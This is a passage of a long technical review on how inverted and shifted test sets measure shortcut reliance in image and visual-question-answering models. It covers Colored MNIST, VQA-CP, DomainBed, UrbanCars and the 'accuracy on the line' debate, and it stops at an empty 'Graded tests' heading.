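A score on the inverted test describes one trained network, and the same method can produce very different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 networks with different settings for each method and kept the best (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). When they chose the best network using held-out images like those in training, standard training scored 10.0% on the inverted test and IRM scored 10.1%. When they used held-out images like those in the test, standard training scored 30.0% and IRM scored 65.2%. Changing the images used to choose the settings therefore widened the gap between the two methods from 0.1 to 35.2 points.

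Averaging over several test sets can hide this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on each of the three sets in turn, training on the other two. Under the first way of choosing settings, standard training averaged 52.0%, about what guessing would give, but the individual scores were 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. The two high scores came from networks whose training data included the inverted set. Across that data, colour agreed with the label about half the time, so shape was the better predictor.

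### Reading a score from the inverted test

A network that had learned nothing would get about half the images right. One that is wrong 83% of the time must have learned a feature whose relation to the label is reversed in the test set, and in Colored MNIST the only such feature is colour. A model that had swapped the two labels would also score below 50%, but it would do so on the in-distribution test too. If a fixed model scores higher in distribution than on the inverted test, *A* must be larger than *C*.

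A model can score above chance, however, and still rely on the shortcut. The invented model that follows the shortcut has a reliance gap of 35 points and gets 63.5% on the inverted test. Chance also depends on the number of labels. It is 25% for the four dog breeds in Spawrious, so a network that scored 47% was above chance but could still have used the background for many of its answers.

*Accuracy at chance* is the hardest result to interpret. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public attempt to reproduce the experiment, reports that the most common failure is a network that gives the same output for every image. This happens when the penalty for non-invariant features is too strong relative to the ordinary training objective. The network scores 50% on every set, so its reliance gap is zero, but it has learned nothing about digits or colours.

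A model that has learned a good deal about the digits can get almost the same score. If it judged a third of the images by colour and read the digit perfectly in the rest, it would score 53% on the inverted test, with a reliance gap of 33 points.

That makes it difficult to assess a result from Salaudeen and Koyejo's *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022). They designed a training method to separate stable features from changing ones. One version scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% on the three colour settings, while standard training scored 71.8%, 72.8% and 10.0%. Because their method's scores are similar across the settings, they infer that it uses information that holds in all three.

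The 53.0% shows that the network was not simply following colour. But the three scores come from three networks, each trained on two settings and tested on the third, so comparing them does not give the reliance gap of any one network. All three scores are also far below the 73% that a network can reach from shape, and so close to 50% that they have little room to differ.

A model that reads the digits should score about 75%. If a network with standard training gets that score, it is natural to conclude that it reads the digits, since its training data give it no reason to reverse colour. But a model could also score 75% without looking at the digits, by reversing colour for five eighths of the images and guessing the rest. Researchers who know that the test is inverted can build that knowledge into their method, on purpose or not. On a second test set where colour agrees with the label 90%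 of the time, the digit reader still scores 75%, but the model that reverses colour scores 25%.

Shape alone cannot produce a score well above 75%, so such a score is evidence that the model uses colour in reverse. Luck can account for only a small excess. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) reports a test set of 10,000 images, so the share of unflipped labels varies by about 0.4 percentage points between random draws. A model that used only shape and read every digit correctly might score 76%, but would be very unlikely to score 77%.

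Eastwood and colleagues' adapting method scores 88.7% on the inverted test. It first learns to classify by shape, then uses this classifier to give the unlabelled test images provisional labels. Only about 70% of these labels are correct, but that is enough to learn which colour goes with which label in the new data. The method then corrects for their errors and uses colour and shape together. Its scores in the table form a U because colour is most informative when it almost always or almost never agrees with the label.

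Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, found the same U-shaped pattern with a related method on coloured digits and chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the accompanying feature. Over 21 mixtures, the AUC of a model with standard training fell steadily as the test data moved away from the training data, while the AUC of models designed to be invariant stayed flat. The adapting model did better than the invariant ones except near the balanced point, where sex carries no information about the disease.

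Sun and colleagues argue that if a disease is more common in one group of patients at a particular hospital, a model that ignores that difference loses useful information. For someone who wants the most accurate predictions at that hospital, a score above the cap is a success. The score is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence of invariance, because a model that scores 88.7% on inverted Colored MNIST relies on colour almost as heavily as one that scores 10%.

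Most inverted tests have no such cap. In Waterbirds, on a test set with *q* = 0.05, a model that identified every bird correctly would score 100%, and one that always predicted the opposite of the bird type associated with the background would score 95%. Without deliberate label errors, there is no range of scores that only the reversed shortcut can reach.

### Equal accuracy and invariance

A model is invariant to colour if its answer stays the same whenever only the colour of an image changes. The reliance gap instead compares average accuracy on two different groups of images. An invariant model has *A* = *C* only if both groups are equally hard. Colored MNIST meets this condition because it swaps colours at random, regardless of how legible the digit is. In natural photographs, the conflicting examples may also be darker or show the animal in a more unusual pose, so even an invariant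 model can have a gap.

Even when the groups are equally hard, *A* = *C* does not establish that a model is invariant to colour. Suppose a model follows colour for a random third of the digits, predicts the opposite of what colour indicates for another third, and uses shape for the rest. It gets 58% of both the aligned and the conflicting images right, so its accuracy is the same at every value of *q*. But two thirds of its answers would change if someone recoloured the image. The two effects of colour cancel out in the average, so neither an inverted test nor separate scores for aligned and conflicting images can detect them. That requires testing the model on the same digit in both colours.

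Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence in ordinary training, but some methods are designed to equalise scores. Krueger and colleagues propose a method that penalises differences in error between training sets. On Colored MNIST, a stronger penalty made accuracy more even across colour settings. They warn that the penalty can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, even where some examples are less noisy than others. A small gap is therefore more informative when accuracy is also close to that of a control such as the greyscale network.

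## Can a model pass an inverted test without learning the concept?

Yes, and researchers have found three ways it happens on standard benchmarks. A model can reverse the shortcut, which works because the test set reverses it too. Its developers can train many versions and keep the one that does best on the test. Or the model can rely on a second shortcut that the test leaves intact.

### Reversing the answers: VQA-CP

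In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Many models guess from the question alone, for example by answering "2" to anything that begins with "how many". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP so that such guesses would fail (*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, 2017).

"Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer" pooled the labelled parts of an existing dataset, VQA, and grouped the questions by type and correct answer. The type is the first few words, such as "What color is the". "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is white and the plate is black. A program then assigned whole groups to the training set or the test set, until the test set had about a third of the data.

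No group appears in both sets, so an answer that is common for a question type in training should never be right for that type in the test. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set. The program also chose training groups that covered the words in the test groups. In the second version, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain a model's failure.

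Existing models did much worse on the new split. The winner of a 2016 competition on the original data fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a network that never saw the pictures fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type fell from 32.1% to 8.8%. (It should have scored zero, but the people who wrote the answers sometimes disagreed.)

The split is good at exposing a model that follows the training frequencies, but it also rewards a model that goes against them. If the common answer to a yes/no question is almost always wrong, a model can get almost every such question right by giving the other answer, without using the picture.

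The simplest method in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) counts how often each answer occurs in the training set for each of 65 question types. It then guesses at random, giving each answer a probability proportional to the inverse of its frequency. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions. The best published methods in the paper's comparison scored 72.8% and 31.1%.

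The guesser ignored answers that were very rare in training, so it chose only among 1, 2 and 3 on number questions, which helps explain its score there. On the remaining questions, which have more than a thousand possible answers, it scored 0.02%.

Teney and colleagues also tested an ordinary trained network using its second-choice answer instead of its top one. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 82.4% on yes/no questions and from 12.2% to 27.6% on number questions. But on 8,000 questions held out from the training data, overall accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.9%.

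Their last method is closer to the published ones. It adds copies of the training questions with random pictures attached, and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high score on those copies. The penalty is meant to stop the network from being confident without visual evidence, but a strong penalty also makes it less likely to choose whichever answer is common in training. With a strong penalty, the network scored 55.4% overall on the test set, against 38.8% for the ordinary network and 52.0% for the best published method. Almost none of this gain came from the questions that are hard to guess, where accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point.

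The table gives the yes/no scores. The first two columns are for the same trained model, and the last is for a copy retrained on VQA v2, the dataset used to make the second version of VQA-CP.

| Method | Held-out VQA-CP training data | VQA-CP test set | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by training frequency | 70.1% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Guess by inverse frequency | 55.4% | 83.3% | 64.1% |
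| Ordinary network | 79.5% | 43.0% | 77.7% |
| Network with top answer crossed out | 44.1% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| Network with strong random-picture penalty | 64.2% | 83.9% | 76.5% |

Researchers usually retrained their VQA-CP methods on VQA v2 to show that the methods did no harm on ordinary data, but this check hid the damage. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. The inverse of an even distribution is also even, so inverting the frequencies changes little. It lowered the guesser's score by 15 points on held-out VQA-CP data but by only 1.4 points on VQA v2. The random-picture penalty lowered the network's score by 15 points on VQA-CP and 1 point on VQA v2. Crossing out the top answer does visible harm on both datasets because it discards the network's best answer whatever the frequencies are.

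Teney and colleagues found that most methods used the known construction of the split, either by design or inadvertently. One used the question-type labels from which Agrawal and colleagues had built the split. Teney and colleagues do not accuse anyone of cheating on purpose.

Two of the audit's three NeurIPS 2020 reviewers asked whether other datasets had the same fault, and some do. On inverted Colored MNIST, a model that reverses the colour rule scores higher than one that reads the digits. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, each dog breed swaps backgrounds with a fixed partner breed, so a model with the pairs built in could identify every test dog's breed from the background. This wouldn't work on the Waterbirds test set, because half the birds of each type appear on each background.

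### Choosing the model on the test set

Developers usually train many versions of a network with different settings, then keep the one that scores highest on a *validation set*, a separate set of held-out examples. The validation set normally comes from the same distribution as the test set. That isn't possible when the shift is supposed to stay hidden during development, because examples that resemble the test set would reveal it. Examples held out from the training data still contain the training correlation, so they favour versions that use the shortcut.

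VQA-CP came without an official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that almost all of its users had used the test set to choose their models. This is bad practice with any test, but it does more damage with an inverted one, because the settings that work best on the test, such as when to stop training, can be very different from those that work best on the training data. Random guessing can beat a trained network on yes/no questions, so the best-scoring version of a network may be one that has hardly learned anything.

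Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect of the selection rule with DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several *domains*, collections that differ in, for example, drawing style, camera location or, in Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label. They trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, tested them on the domain left out, and compared standard training with eight specialised methods.

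They tried three ways of choosing among model versions. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that work best on the omitted domains. The third uses images from the test domain. They do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but include it for comparison.

| Images used to choose the version | Standard training, all seven datasets | Best specialised method, all seven | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
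|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat standard training by more than one point on average under any rule. IRM, the method Colored MNIST was made for, went from 1.0 point behind standard training under the first rule to 0.3 points ahead when the version was chosen using the test domain. That lead came from Colored MNIST, and IRM was still about 1.8 points behind on the other six datasets.

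IRM's gain on Colored MNIST is real, since standard training produced nothing comparable on the inverted set in the same number of attempts. But a developer without inverted data could not have identified the good network among the twenty.

Information about the test can leak in less obvious ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists looking at the test images while choosing settings, training on unlabelled test images, and tuning a method to improve its published benchmark scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds pretraining to this list. Most networks in this field start from one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and some test domains also consist of photographs.

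On a dataset of household and office objects, Yu and colleagues scored 67.9% when they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet and 65.5% when they trained all of it. Training more of the network on the training domains lowered the score, so much of the accuracy must have come from ImageNet. They then re-ran ten methods using pretraining without labels and, on the two largest datasets, tested each trained model on two domains. One method fell from third place to eighth, and another rose from seventh to second. The ranking under the old protocol was therefore a poor guide to which methods learn most from their training domains.

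### Moving to another shortcut

Most of the test sets described so far break one correlation. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when the training data contain two correlations. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a street or a rural scene, with a second object beside it. The object is either urban, such as a fire hydrant or a stop sign, or rural, such as a cow or a horse.

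The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images. The two matches are independent, so both cues point to the correct label in 90.25% of images, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 8,000 images, so both cues are wrong in about 20. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object.

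The table shows how many points each network's accuracy fell below its in-distribution score when one or both cues pointed to the wrong label. Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives extra weight to whichever group of images has the highest error, so it needs labels for the shortcut. CutMix is a general-purpose technique that pastes patches of one training image into another.

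| Training method | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |

A researcher who knew only about the background would train with background labels, test on images with the wrong background, and see the loss shrink from 15 points to 4. This would look like a success even though the loss from a wrong object had more than doubled.

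Some methods try to avoid the need for labels by using a briefly trained network's mistakes to identify images that conflict with a shortcut. Their results depend on how long that network is trained. With one such method, EIIL, training it for one pass through the data led to losses of 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object, while two passes led to losses of 21.5 and 6.8. This appears to be because networks learn the background first. After one pass, a standard network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of images and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

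Li and colleagues interpret these results as a game of Whac-A-Mole, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another, but a larger loss of accuracy does not quite establish that. *Peel, Don't Whack*, from November 2026, offers a simpler explanation based on a linear model in which each cue has a fixed strength, which is added if the cue indicates the correct label and subtracted if it indicates the wrong one. Suppose the car has a strength of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object indicates the wrong label, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. If training then removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong. The model relies on the object as much as before, but the background no longer helps to offset it.

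In this linear model, removing a cue can lower accuracy in some groups but never in the worst one. When both cues are wrong, removing one raises the total in the example from −3 to −1. The same pattern appeared in the paper's neural network, which was trained on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was wrong, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% in the worst group. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

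The group DRO results on UrbanCars fit this explanation, since the drop in accuracy with both cues wrong shrank from 69 points to about 55. The CutMix results do not fit it, because accuracy with both cues wrong was about 10%, compared with 28% for standard training, so the network must have given more weight to the background or less to the car. Telling the two explanations apart for a particular network requires changing each cue while keeping the car the same. *Inference Dynamics* does this on UrbanCars by replacing the background, removing the object, or doing both.

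Several shortcuts can also hide one another. *Peel, Don't Whack* added artificial cues, such as a coloured tint, a border and a patch in the corner, to pictures of cats and dogs. With four cues, a standard network scored 99.2% in distribution and 0.0% in its worst group. With eight, randomising any single cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a check that counted changed answers found no shortcut. The network would therefore have scored well on a test set that inverted one of those cues.

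When a dataset wasn't built for an experiment, nobody has a list of the cues a model might use as shortcuts. Li and colleagues discovered that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do, so the ordinary score could not reveal the shortcut. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50, a standard network.

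They also report that training on pictures with altered textures, a well-known way to reduce reliance on texture, made the watermark problem worse. One piece of evidence is that the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after this training and by 30 without it. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures, too few to be strong evidence. The UrbanCars differences are far larger.

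The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that tests of this kind mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, and do not assess whether it uses relevant features instead. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once, but acknowledges that how shortcuts interact is still poorly understood.

### Remedies

The easiest fix is to score the same trained model on both distributions. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training data for this purpose, and the yes/no scores in the table show how well this comparison exposes inversion. However, it does not establish how large a loss is acceptable. A model that stops using a real correlation should lose some accuracy where the correlation holds, so a two-point drop could reflect either a loss of skill or just the effect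 of ignoring the shortcut. The comparison also does not reveal a second shortcut that predicts the label equally well in both sets.

Teney and colleagues also advise VQA-CP users to leave out yes/no and number questions, which are easier to guess, because including them makes the overall score very easy to inflate. A simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy, so a developer could use the inverse-frequency guesser for yes/no and number questions and an ordinary network for the rest. The audit's figures imply that about 29% of test questions are yes/no and 15% ask for a number. The combination would therefore score about 56%, higher than any published method in the audit, even though it is no better than the ordinary network at using the images.

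On the hard-to-guess questions alone, the gains are smaller but more believable. With a moderate setting, the random-picture penalty raised the test score by 2.0 points and lowered the score on held-out training data by 2.3. Unshuffling, a published method, gained 4.7 points on the test set with a loss of only 0.8. Even that gain may come partly from knowledge of the split, since unshuffling works best on VQA-CP when it receives the question types. The advice to look only at hard-to-guess questions also has no equivalent for a task like Waterbirds, which has only two possible answers.

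Testing each model on several different shifts makes it harder to tune for any one of them. Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a developer gains by choosing settings on the test data. In one comparison, the gain was 1.26 points with one test domain, 0.84 with two and 0.72 with three. Across all four of their comparisons, using three domains instead of one cut the gain by 35% to 79%. These figures may not carry over to inverted tests, because the domains differ in features such as scenery and drawing style, and none reverses a correlation.

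Using several shifts helps with multiple shortcuts only if the shifts cover the right ones, and the number of combinations doubles with each added cue. Methods that are given the cues can do very well on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues' method, which swaps backgrounds and objects between classes during training, reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were wrong to 5.9 points. *Peel, Don't Whack* raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact edits of both cues. When AI models had to propose the cues and edit the images, accuracy reached 72.0%. In the same experiments, an older method called JTT, which uses shortcut labels for its validation images, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

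Hiding how the test set was built would stop developers from designing a method around it, but other researchers need those details to judge whether the test is any good, and anyone who knows that a benchmark is about shortcuts can guess that it reverses one. Hiding only some information is more practical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 looks at the test domain and suggested adding random noise to the reported accuracy as an alternative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* proposes publishing the ranking of methods without their scores.

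None of these measures would do much to protect a test as sensitive as inverted Colored MNIST. Using test images to choose among versions raised IRM's score there by 55 points, even with a limit of 20 looks. Noise would have to be very large to hide a difference of that size, and a developer could still tell from a ranking which of the 20 versions was best.

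## How far should the test distribution depart from the training one?

A test designer can weaken the training correlation, remove it or reverse it. A mild shift resembles real use, where a new hospital or camera location differs only partly from the old ones. But a model that relies on a shortcut may lose too little accuracy under a mild shift for anyone to notice. A severe shift makes the reliance obvious, but its examples may seldom occur in practice, and it penalises models for using context that would help them in real use. It can also lower every model's score so far that the scores mean very little.

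Salaudeen and Koyejo seem to have run into this last problem when they rearranged PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The task was to tell elephants, giraffes and horses from dogs, guitars, houses and people. In one set, the first group appeared in paintings and the second group in cartoons. A second set reversed this, and a third contained only photographs. They trained models on two sets at a time and tested them on the remaining one. Models trained the standard way scored 97.6% on the photographs but only 31.2% and 42.8% on the two sets where style pointed to the wrong label.

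One version of their own method scored between 62% and 65% on all three sets. On one set, it scored 62.8%, exactly what IRM got when they used test images to choose IRM's settings. Both networks may have given the more common label to every picture, so the method's apparently large gain in the worst case may be misleading.

### Accuracy on the line

A distribution shift often leaves the ranking of models almost unchanged, though in theory it could rearrange the ranking completely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. When they plotted each model's score on a shifted test against its score on an in-distribution test, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts.

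The plots use a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 98% about 2. A straight trend can't continue for long on a percentage scale, which stops at 100%. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
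|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small everyday pictures | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

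Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, on more data or with different settings moved it along the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, but not off it. If that were true everywhere, developers could make models more robust just by raising their ordinary accuracy, and shortcuts that help in training but do harm elsewhere would have to be rare.

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% accuracy in distribution had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from a hospital absent from their training data.

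### Does the line mean that a test is too mild?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the shifted test, because such a test cannot reveal the harm a shortcut does. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can reveal this harm only if the correlation between the shortcut and the label is reversed or becomes weak enough relative to noise.

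How weak is weak enough depends on how well a model could do without the shortcut. Take one model that uses the shortcut, with accuracy *A* on aligned examples and a lower accuracy *C* on conflicting ones. A second model ignores the shortcut and has accuracy *E* on both. If a share *q* of the test is aligned, the first model scores *C* + *q*(*A* − *C*), so the second model wins only if

*q* < (*E* − *C*) / (*A* − *C*).

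With *A* = 95%, *C* = 60% and *E* = 78%, the threshold is 51%. A test set with *q* = 70% would depart considerably from a training correlation of 90%, but the model that uses the shortcut would still score higher, at 84.5% to 78%.

On Colored MNIST, *E* is about 75% for a model that uses only shape, and a rule that follows colour has *A* = 100% and *C* = 0%. The threshold is therefore about 75% agreement, well above the point where the correlation reverses. Eastwood and colleagues report scores with a similar crossing. Standard training and IRM score about the same at 70% agreement, and IRM scores higher below that.

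The formula also suggests that a designer can check a proposed test by training a control that has no access to the shortcut, like the greyscale network, and seeing whether it does better on that test than a network trained the standard way.

Salaudeen and colleagues examined widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite of datasets with natural shifts. Most showed accuracy on the line, and only a few met the researchers' standard. This may explain why specialised methods did no better than standard training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. A method that removes shortcuts gains little on a test where shortcuts do no harm. Inverted Colored MNIST and Spawrious meet the condition by construction. For natural data, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for outside events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations.

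Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes research concerned mainly with uses where a hidden shortcut could be dangerous, such as medical diagnosis. The article notes that ordinary benchmarks work well most of the time.

The line is an imperfect warning sign, however, because it depends on the models plotted. Suppose three models differ in skill but all have a reliance gap of 35 points.

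| Accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples | In-distribution (*q* = 0.9) | Inverted (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 50% | 81.5% | 53.5% |
| 90% and 55% | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| 95% and 60% | 91.5% | 63.5% |

Models that score higher in distribution also score higher on the inverted test, so the three models' results form a rising line, even though every model loses 28 points and the test is as severe as the one on Colored MNIST. The line disappears only if the models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut.

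If models' accuracy on the shifted test set doesn't rise linearly with their accuracy on the original distribution, that doesn't necessarily mean they relied on a shortcut. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker linear relationship when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, which makes the pictures harder to see but doesn't reverse any correlation between a feature and the label.

### Failures hidden in an average

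Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also score higher on an out-of-distribution benchmark overall, the benchmark may contain many examples on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for a fixed-size subset on which the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy did worst, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

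When models were tested on chest X-rays from a collection they had not trained on, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their in-distribution accuracy. But in a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. The overall correlation can still be positive if accuracy varies much more between models on the remaining images. A model that scores 1 point lower than another on 77% of the images and 10 points higher on the other 23% scores 1.5 points higher overall.

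The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up 6% of the test set for PACS, 25% for wildlife photographs and about half for online comments.

A search like this could pick out meaningless subsets, so its results need to be compared with those from other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets had a strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so neither chance nor difficulty alone explains the result. In the wildlife photographs, the selected pictures tended to show partly hidden animals or to come from infrared cameras, which fits a model that relies on daylight and a clear central view. The X-ray subset is harder to interpret. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that 68% of its images had a label for other pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full test set, and this difference does not identify a shortcut.

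### When higher accuracy in training conditions means lower accuracy elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found an inverse relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17 without selecting test examples to find it. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every original network, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

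The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so the pattern was easy to miss. Teney and colleagues then used a training method that pushes copies of a classifier to rely on different features. It produced 24,000 more models with a much wider range of scores, and the decline became obvious. When they plotted only the models from standard training that were trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the pattern vanished. They believe earlier studies missed it by sampling too narrow a range of models.

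They link the patterns on such a graph to different kinds of shift.

| Pattern across models | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild |
| Similar in-distribution accuracy but very different shifted accuracy | Several features work in training, and only some of them work in the test |
| One accuracy rises as the other falls | A feature that helps in training is misleading in the test |
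| Shifted accuracy is low for every model | The shift is so severe that nothing useful carries over |

In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test were also inversely related, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. There, the training pass with the highest in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for the shifted test. Teney and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's published results on three natural language inference tests with severe shifts. On that group's question-answering tests, which had milder shifts, the two accuracies rose together.

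Wrong training labels can also produce a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels until the networks fitted every training label. The test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, accuracy on this shifted test set rose with in-distribution accuracy, but when many were wrong, it fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

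The same reversal appeared in satellite images, where the researchers made the region of the world predict the label and added label noise with a probability of 50%. They trained more than 400 networks across these experiments. Networks that did not memorise all the noisy labels again showed a rising line, though it was less regular than the line for networks with clean labels.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right one, and those details may change in the test. For a linear classifier, they prove that a shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. The proof assumes that the classifier gives each of those features some minimum weight, that the shift tends to push against those weights, and that the example is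 not too far from the decision boundary.

In their linear simulations, when labels were noisy, a larger training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports the opposite effect of more data on another version of Colored MNIST. Standard training was 13 points behind a greyscale control with 500 training images, but only 3 points behind with 2,000. Cleaner labels may explain the disagreement, because the greyscale control reached 93%, which would hardly be possible if a quarter of the test labels were random errors.

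These results weaken the case for using the line as a test of benchmarks. Sanyal and colleagues put a shortcut into both training sets, but the networks trained on clean labels still showed accuracy on the line. The slope therefore depended on label noise and memorisation as well as the shortcut.

### The case for natural shifts and useful context

A developer who wants to know how a model will perform at a new hospital needs test data from other hospitals, with whatever differences those hospitals bring. Artificial tests are a poor substitute. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still show large drops in accuracy on the ten real-world datasets in WILDS.

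Reversing a correlation also treats any use of the accompanying feature as a mistake, though the feature may carry real information. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) argues that some real applications need features that vary between places for good predictions, and proposes randomising only the misleading ones during training. Lynch and colleagues, who built Spawrious to reverse backgrounds, agree that people use context too. They consider a feature harmful when it is enough to trigger a label even when the object is absent from the picture.

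Ignoring context can greatly reduce accuracy. In a deployment where the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the invented model with *A* = 95% and *C* = 60% gets 91.5% of cases right, while the one that ignores the shortcut gets 78%. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their method gives up this kind of accuracy to be safe against the worst case. They add that standard training may be enough for someone who expects only the kinds of variation already in the training data.

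*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar drawback in two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The researchers raised the share of shortcut-breaking examples in the models' additional training from 0% to 100%, and used different types of shortcut for training and testing. As the share rose, accuracy improved on examples with unfamiliar shortcuts and fell on ordinary ones. It may have fallen because the models stopped using helpful context, but they may also have learned to avoid answers that look obvious.

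Natural tests are poorly suited to measuring reliance on a shortcut because many things change at once, and the suspected shortcut may not be among them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* also cites evidence that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a score on a different dataset captures the failures that matter in use. It compares such scores with specific, documented shortcuts in question-answering models.

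Average accuracy in the expected setting is also the wrong goal when the errors fall on the people who most need a correct answer, as with the chest-drain shortcut.

### Graded tests

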